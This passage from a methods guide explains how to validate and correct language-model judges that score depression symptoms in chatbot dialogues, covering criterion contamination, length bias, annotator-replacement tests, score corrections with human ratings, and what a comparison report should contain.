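A judge can agree almost perfectly with a clinician because the clinician has already asked the patient for the answers. If the clinician asks "Have you had trouble sleeping?" and gives a point when the patient says yes, the judge only has to notice the "yes". Psychologists call this criterion contamination, meaning that the reference score comes partly from the same information the judge uses to predict it.

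Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured the effect in 110 participants from a university. Each participant had two interviews. One covered their life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. In the other, they answered ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression, and their answers produced the reference score. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the symptoms from each transcript.

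| | Symptom interview | Life history |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the symptom-interview score | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Symptoms correctly classified | 97% | 79% |
| Correlation with the participant's own PHQ-9 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The symptom-interview transcript had a clear advantage only against the score from that same interview. Against the PHQ-9, which participants filled in separately, the two transcripts did equally well. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B showed a similar pattern. The PHQ-9 and the symptom-interview score correlated at only 0.58, so a judge couldn't have been expected to do much better than 0.55.

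Li and colleagues conclude that agreement on the symptom interview tests reliability, with the judge acting as a second rater, while predicting the score from a different conversation tests validity. They count the study by Kebe and colleagues as a test of reliability because its judges read the same interviews that produced the MADRS ratings. The study by Jin and colleagues is a mixed case because its chatbot's questions repeat the questionnaire, but the diagnosis came from an earlier psychiatric assessment.

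High agreement on a symptom interview is still useful, since a judge that fails this easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one. But the result doesn't extend to free conversation. Even in the life histories, some questions touched on sleep and appetite, but leaving out those symptoms changed the correlation by at most 0.04.

Having the raters and the judge read the same transcript is an advantage when comparing chatbots. The purpose is to find out whether the judge treats the two speakers' words differently, and a second reader is the right standard for that. The validation dialogues have to resemble the ones the team will score later. A fixed script with a question for every item makes agreement easy, so if the team validates the judge on scripted interviews and then applies it to ordinary chats, it may greatly underestimate the judge's errors.

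### People may respond to length too

Length and style can affect human raters too. In Du and colleagues' experiment, people chose the longer of two spoken replies slightly more often, and a trained rater may also find a long complaint more serious than a short one. Length can also irritate people. One psychologist in Pombal and colleagues' study wrote of a wordy chatbot, "I found myself having to re-read it multiple times".

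If the judge and the raters share a bias, comparing them can't reveal the shared part. For example, if length adds 2 points to the raters' totals for the verbose speaker and 7 to the judge's, the regression shows only the 5-point difference.

To check this, the team can prepare a symptom extract of each transcript. It contains every passage that is evidence for or against a symptom, word for word, with the interviewer's question and any details of time and frequency. The team randomly assigns each rater to score either the full transcripts or the extracts, so that no one sees both versions of a dialogue. The judge scores both versions. The results might look like this.

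| | Verbose speaker | Terse speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, full transcripts | 20.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| Raters, extracts | 18.5 | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| Judge 1, full transcripts | 24.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Judge 1, extracts | 19.5 | 16.0 | 3.5 |

The text that the extracts leave out adds 1 point to the raters' gap and 4.5 points to the judge's. The judge's differential bias on full transcripts is 5 points when measured against the raters' scores for the same transcripts, and 6 points when measured against their scores for the extracts. On the extracts, the judge's gap differs from the raters' by only 1.5 points, so most of the judge's error comes from the omitted text.

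The person who prepares the extracts can miss a symptom, especially in a long transcript, which would make the verbose speaker seem too healthy. A second person should check a sample against the originals. Cheerful remarks about work or friends are evidence too, and leaving them out would exaggerate the symptoms. The verbose speaker's extracts will probably still be longer, so using extracts reduces the effect of length without removing it.

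### Can the judge replace a rater?

A team may also want a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge is good enough to stand in for a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this, which needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 dialogues.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and asks whether the judge or the missing rater comes closer to the others. Suppose three raters give a dialogue 18, 20 and 25 points, and the judge gives it 21. With the third rater left out, the remaining scores are 18 and 20. The judge's distance from them is

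√(((21 − 18)² + (21 − 20)²) / 2) = 2.2

and the third rater's distance, calculated the same way, is 6.1. The judge wins this comparison. Over all dialogues, the team calculates how often the judge does at least as well as the missing rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge.

The judge can do somewhat worse than a human rater and still pass, because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 20 percentage points for comparisons with experts. For example, if the judge does at least as well as the expert in 50% of the dialogues, and the expert does at least as well as the judge in 60%, the judge is within the allowance and can pass that comparison with enough data. A significance test, corrected for multiple comparisons, determines whether the judge beats each rater once the allowance is included. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half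 of the raters.

A judge can pass on a whole dataset and still fail on parts of it. One of the ten datasets in the study contained ratings of chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers. All six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A depression judge could likewise pass on sleep and fail on worthlessness, so the team should run the test on each item as well as on the total.

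The test also can't detect a bias that the raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numeric scores, the ideal judge gives the average of the raters' scores, so if all the raters give extra points for length, the ideal judge does too.

Having the same three people score every dialogue is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to dialogues scored by different raters. It draws three human scores for each dialogue, replaces one with the judge's and calculates how much disagreement changes. It repeats this many times with resampled dialogues, and the judge passes if the team can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 dialogues are often enough.

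Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. With a standard step-by-step prompt, the judges passed in only 71 of 201 combinations. With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95, but choosing the best method after seeing the results makes passing easier.

Both tests combine the dialogues of all speakers. A judge could be closer than most raters on the terse speaker's dialogues, further away on the verbose speaker's, and still pass on average. Testing each speaker separately would catch some of these cases, but a judge can pass for both speakers and still score one 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low. The regression is therefore needed even for a judge that passes.

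## Correcting scores and reporting a comparison between models

Judge 1 scored the verbose speaker 8 points above the terse one, while trained raters who read the same kind of dialogues found a gap of 3. A team that has human ratings for some dialogues can use them to correct the judge's scores for the rest. Every correction assumes that some feature of the judge's errors is the same in the rated and unrated dialogues.

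### Four corrections

The simplest correction subtracts the same offset from every total. Judge 1 scores the verbose speaker 4 points too high and the terse one 1 point too low, so its average offset is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from each total brings the overall level in line with the raters, but it assumes that the judge makes the same error for both speakers and leaves the gap between them at 8 points.

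Subtracting a separate offset for each speaker model removes the differential bias. The verbose speaker's average falls from 24 to 20 and the terse speaker's rises from 16 to 17, so the gap narrows from 8 to 3. This correction assumes only that the judge's average error for each speaker is the same in new dialogues as in the rated ones. It takes more rating work, because each chatbot added to the comparison needs its own rated dialogues.

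A fitted line allows the error to change with the score:

corrected total = a + b × judge's total

This helps when a judge exaggerates or compresses differences in severity. If the judge's totals and the raters' totals each have a standard deviation of 8 for each speaker, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 5, a single line fitted to all the rated dialogues has a slope of about 0.72 and narrows the gap between speakers to 5.8 points. Narrowing it to 3 points requires a separate intercept, a, for each speaker.

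| Correction | Verbose speaker | Terse speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| One offset | 22.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| One offset per speaker | 20.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| One line for both speakers | 21.4 | 15.6 | 5.8 |

Correcting scores with a fitted line can also shrink a real difference. If a judge is unbiased but a fifth of the variance in its totals is random error, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.8. That slope is appropriate for a single dialogue, where an unusually high total is probably partly due to random error. But random error averages out over hundreds of dialogues, so the judge's raw averages would correctly show a true 10-point gap between two chatbots. A line fitted on other speakers' dialogues would reduce that gap to 8 points.

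Resetting the cut-off assumes the least about the scores, only that higher ones mean more severe symptoms. A one-point difference can represent a different change in severity for the judge than for the raters. If raters give 30 of 100 dialogues a total of 20 or more, the team finds the cut-off that 30 of the 100 reach on the judge's scores, perhaps 26, and uses that instead of 20. The result is a yes or no for each dialogue, so this method can correct the share of dialogues that screen positive but not the average total. Using one cut-off for both chatbots also leaves any differential bias in place.

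### What 40 questionnaires could repair

Lin tried several corrections on the 880 configurations, using 200 random splits of the main set. In each split, Lin used the PHQ-8 totals of 40 participants to identify the configurations that ranked people reasonably well (538 on average) and to derive the correction, then tested the result on the other 149 participants.

| Correction | Chance that two judges disagree | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
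|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut-off of 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Fit a line | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Match the share of positives | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Resetting the cut-off to match the share of positives raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and lowered disagreement between judges from 40% to 20%. A repeat with 86 other participants gave almost the same result. Disagreement stayed at about 20% even with 80 labelled participants instead of 40, because a new cut-off doesn't change how each judge ranks people.

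An accuracy of 75% is only five percentage points higher than the 70% a judge would get by clearing everyone, since only 30% of the participants had screened positive on their own questionnaire. Judges that all cleared everyone would also never disagree. Part of the improvement therefore comes from flagging fewer people. This is clearest when the offset is subtracted, as the corrected judges missed about six in ten of the positives. One likely reason is that many of these judges used a narrower range of scores than the participants did, so lowering their scores left few totals above 10.

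Lin predicted before the analysis that correcting scores with 40 labels would at least halve the spread in the share of people flagged. The prediction failed, because the planned correction reduced the spread between the most and least severe configurations from 100 percentage points to 58. The results in the table come from exploratory analyses that Lin added later.

The majority decision of the corrected judges was right for 78% of participants, compared with 75% for a single judge. Excluding participants on whom fewer than 80% of the judges agreed raised the figure to 86%, but it removed 21 of the 45 positives and only 22 of the 104 negatives. Reporting only the dialogues on which judges agree may therefore leave out many of the speakers with symptoms.

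### Corrections from another setting or another model

Lin also subtracted the main set's offsets from the scores in the repeat. The median share of participants flagged fell from 51% to 23%, which was closer to the 34% who had screened positive on their own questionnaire, but too low instead of too high. The repeat used a different interviewer and automatic transcripts, and the judges' offsets had evidently changed too. The main set's cut-offs worked better, flagging 37%. This was a single transfer between two sets from one laboratory, so it doesn't establish that cut-offs generally carry over better than offsets.

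Using one chatbot's correction for another can be worse than using none. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as right or wrong. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then applied a standard correction from epidemiology:

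corrected share = (share marked right + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If both models get the same correction, it divides the difference between them by the denominator. The denominator was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so the correction changed the difference from −12.7 points to −33.0, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The uncorrected difference was already in the wrong direction, and the correction made it 2.6 times as large, with an interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin.

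For Gemma's answers the denominator was only 0.09, so the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and no correction fully made up for this. A correction with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

These judges gave yes-or-no marks rather than symptom totals, but the same problem arises when a team measures a judge's offset on one chatbot and subtracts it from another chatbot's scores. A new version of the same chatbot may also need a new correction, particularly if its replies are longer or differ in style.

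### Combining many judged dialogues with a few rated ones

Human ratings are expensive and judge scores are cheap, so a team will usually have many more of the latter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two without assuming that the model's predictions are accurate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to language-model judges. For each chatbot,

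corrected average = judge's average on many dialogues − judge's average error on the rated dialogues

This is the same as subtracting an offset for each speaker model. The method's main contribution is a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both the offset and the judge's average.

The running example shows how much this matters. The judge scores 400 dialogues from each chatbot, with a standard deviation of 8, and raters score 44 separate ones, on which the judge's error has a standard deviation of 5. The raw gap is 8, the differential bias is 5 and the corrected gap is 3. Its standard error is

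√(2 × (8² / 400 + 5² / 44)) = 1.2

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4. A team that ignored the judge's bias would report a gap of 8 with an interval from 6.9 to 9.1, which looks much more precise but excludes the corrected value altogether.

The judge's scores still make the estimate more precise. If the raters' totals also have a standard deviation of 8, the 44 rated dialogues per chatbot would give an interval from −0.3 to 6.3 on their own. Matching the precision of the combined estimate with raters alone would take 88 dialogues per chatbot. With 400 judged dialogues per chatbot, the number of human ratings is the main limit on precision. Increasing the judged dialogues to 4,000 per chatbot reduces the standard error only from 1.2 to 1.1, while doubling the rated dialogues instead reduces it to 0.9.

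The rated dialogues have to be a random sample of the kind of dialogue the judge scores. If the team told a chatbot to write short replies for part of the validation sample, those dialogues are useful for studying length but should not count towards the average error in ordinary dialogues.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that combining a poor judge's scores with human ratings can give a less precise estimate than the human ratings alone. If the judge's error had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2, compared with 1.7 from the raters alone. The improved method in *PPI++* avoids this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they follow the human scores less closely. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error slightly, from 1.2 to 1.1.

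In Lin's interviews, the judges' ratings added almost no precision. Lin estimated the share of participants who would screen positive, using 40 questionnaire totals alone or together with a judge's decisions on everyone. The 95% intervals were about equally wide, at 25 and 27 percentage points. This follows from the variance formula. When 30% of people screen positive, their yes-or-no results have a variance of 0.21. A judge that is wrong about 25% of people, equally often in each direction, has errors with a variance of 0.25, so the correction is harder to estimate than the share itself. The running example assumes a much better judge, and a team should check that assumption before counting on the gain in precision.

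### Adjusting for length

Regression can adjust for length without human ratings. The best-known version comes from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 judge compares each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) predicted the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction was, and how much longer the answer was than the baseline's. They then set the difference in length to zero and calculated the share of comparisons each model would win.

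After the adjustment, a model gained less by writing longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain that improvement (p = 0.07).

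For symptom scores, the equivalent regression is

judge's total = a + b × speaker + c × words + random error

where b is the estimated gap between speakers who write the same amount. It resembles the regression for comparing a judge with human raters, but it predicts the judge's total instead of its error. The coefficient c therefore includes every reason why longer dialogues get higher totals, and one reason is that they mention more symptoms.

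The adjustment can thus remove a real difference and leave bias in place. In the running example, the verbose speaker writes 1,500 more words. Suppose every 100 extra words reveal enough symptoms to raise both the raters' and the judge's totals by 0.2 points, and verbosity bias raises the judge's by another 0.2. The adjustment then subtracts 15 × 0.4 = 6 points from the judge's raw gap of 8. The remaining 2 points are close to the raters' gap of 3, but they are entirely bias unrelated to length, and the adjustment has removed the difference that the raters found.

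*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) avoids this by predicting the judge's error instead, so that any effect of length on the human scores cancels out. Kishore demonstrates the method on simulated scores for 120 short texts, with a length bias built into the judge's scores. The regression detected the bias, while the usual checks of reliability and agreement gave good results despite it. The simulation doesn't measure how large the bias is in real judges, and the method still needs human ratings.

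### Depression can change how much people say

With human patients, another reason not to adjust for length automatically is that slow speech and short answers can be symptoms of depression. *Depression Markers in Speech* (Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that speaking rate is the most studied speech marker, and that people with more severe depression tend to speak more slowly. *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features* followed patients over time and found that their speech tended to slow as their Hamilton depression scores rose (partial correlation −0.32).

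The effect on the length of a transcript may be small. Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification*, found a difference of about 5 words per minute between people above and below the PHQ-8 cut-off. At the speakers' average rate of 143 words per minute, that is about 50 words out of roughly 1,400 in ten minutes of speech.

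Studies disagree on whether depressed people use fewer words. In *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, which covered Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia, depressed participants used fewer words than healthy ones. *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* found no clear difference in word count (medians of 347 and 376), but the patients' sentences were about half as long as the comparison group's. The patients were much older and had less education, which may explain part of the difference in sentence length. The review *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders* concludes that depressed people tend to talk or write less but notes mixed results, including one study that linked depression to longer text messages.

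If depression makes people say less and the judge gives extra points for length, the two effects partly cancel. The regression then underestimates the bias or shows no effect of length. If the judge correctly treats very brief answers as a sign of depression, holding length constant removes that information from the score.

These findings don't apply directly to chatbots, whose usual reply length depends largely on how developers trained and prompted them. Adjusting for length is therefore easier to defend for chatbots than for patients, though it can still remove a real difference in symptoms.

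### Fixed penalties and matched lengths

Some evaluations adjust scores for length at a fixed rate. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) does this for the medical benchmark HealthBench. On the benchmark's hard set, answers lose 7.84 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2. The average answer lengths in the report, about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, imply unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39. The adjustment therefore changes which model scores higher, which is a good reason to publish both adjusted and unadjusted scores, as the report does.

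Another option is to compare only dialogues of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) applied this approach to answers from its fine-tuned medical models and the original models. The fine-tuned version of Apertus 8B beat the original on 75.3% of all questions, but on only 59.5% of those where the two answers were similar in length. For each of four other models, at most 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length, too few for a useful comparison. Like regression, matching doesn't account for differences in how many symptoms two dialogues of equal length had room to reveal.

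When few of the two models' dialogues are similar in length, regression still produces an estimate, but the estimate depends on extending a line into a range without data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval's length control doesn't check for this.

A second scoring method that is less sensitive to length can be more informative than adjusting scores for length. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), an intervention on a Gemma model lowered its empathy scores and also changed the length of its replies. The drop in the judge's scores largely disappeared after controlling for length and prompt. A separate classifier that used only the first 64 tokens of its input showed a drop of 0.20, or 0.19 after the same adjustment for length. Length alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect.

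### Training a model on questionnaire scores

With thousands of reference scores, a team can train a model to predict them directly instead of correcting a judge afterwards. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), using conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B to predict a user's PHQ-9 total from their first week of conversation. The training data included 3,111 users with questionnaire scores and 2,413 more with scores estimated by language models.

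On 422 other users, the predictions were off by an average of 3.98 points and correlated at 0.67 with the questionnaire scores. Judging from the distribution of scores, predicting the average score for everyone would have been off by roughly 5 points, so the improvement is modest. All the researchers work for and own shares in the company that makes Ash.

The errors were largest at the ends of the scale because the model's predictions were too close to the average. It placed only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the right band and was off by an average of 6.4 points for this group. Some of the error may come from the users' questionnaire answers. When Tieleman and colleagues had a language model compare 750 conversations with the users' answers, it found that 10% of the conversations directly contradicted the total score, including a third of the conversations from users with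 minimal scores.

Such a model is poorly suited to comparing two chatbots. Chatbots have no questionnaire scores to train it on, and predictions biased towards the average score of Ash's users would make a very depressed-sounding chatbot and a cheerful one look more alike than they are. The model can also learn to use anything that predicts the questionnaire score among those users, including how much they write.

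### What a report should contain

Lin ends with five checks for anyone who wants to use a language-model rating in clinical care. They can be adapted to a comparison between chatbots.

| Lin's check | What to report for two chatbots |
|---|---|
| Report the range of results | The gap under every judge and reasonable configuration, including those that disagree |
| Fix a neutral configuration and test rewordings | The prompt, answer format and rule for unmentioned symptoms, chosen before seeing the scores, and how far rewording the prompt changes the gap |
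| Calibrate locally, check transfer and measure what remains | The number of rated dialogues per chatbot, the judge's offset for each one, and how often corrected judges still disagree |
| Ask what else the rating reflects | Word counts, the number of items with evidence, and the results of the padding and style tests |
| Freeze the whole system | Exact versions of the chatbots, interviewer, judge and software, with dates |

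Under Fiedler's checklist, a report should also name the correction method, state whether both models share one correction or have their own, and explain which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends a bias-corrected estimate with a confidence interval. The raw result should appear beside the corrected estimate so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

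In the running example, Judge 1 scored the verbose chatbot 8 BDI-II points higher over 400 dialogues per chatbot. After correction with 44 human-rated dialogues from each, the difference was 3 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.4). Judge 2's raw difference was 2 points, and correcting for its differential bias of −1 also gives 3. This agreement is weak confirmation if both corrections rely on the same human ratings.

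### When not to report a difference

A raw gap between two chatbots is a difference in the judge's scores. Without human ratings, a team should present it as a difference in symptoms only if the gap is clearly larger than the effects measured in the padding and style tests could explain, judges from several model families agree on its direction, and it remains when the comparison covers only items with evidence for both chatbots.

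If the corrected interval includes zero, the data establish neither which chatbot conveys more severe symptoms nor that the two are equal. For example, an interval from −1 to 6 is compatible with no difference and with a large one, so the report should give the interval instead of declaring a tie.

Small differences between models need particular caution. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, and the judge seemed about equally reliable for both. Applying the same correction to both models still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When a judge's accuracy is poor or uneven, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the correction that gives the most favourable answer. Choosing the correction before seeing the corrected gap prevents the result from influencing the choice.

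Human ratings can also weaken the comparison. In the earlier example with symptom extracts, the gap between the two chatbots in the raters' scores fell from 3 points to 2 when the raters read only the passages about symptoms. With the same margin of error, the interval around 2 would run from about −0.4 to 4.4, which includes zero. The evidence for a difference would then depend on whether the raters read the full transcripts or the extracts, so the team should report both results without claiming that one chatbot sounds more depressed.
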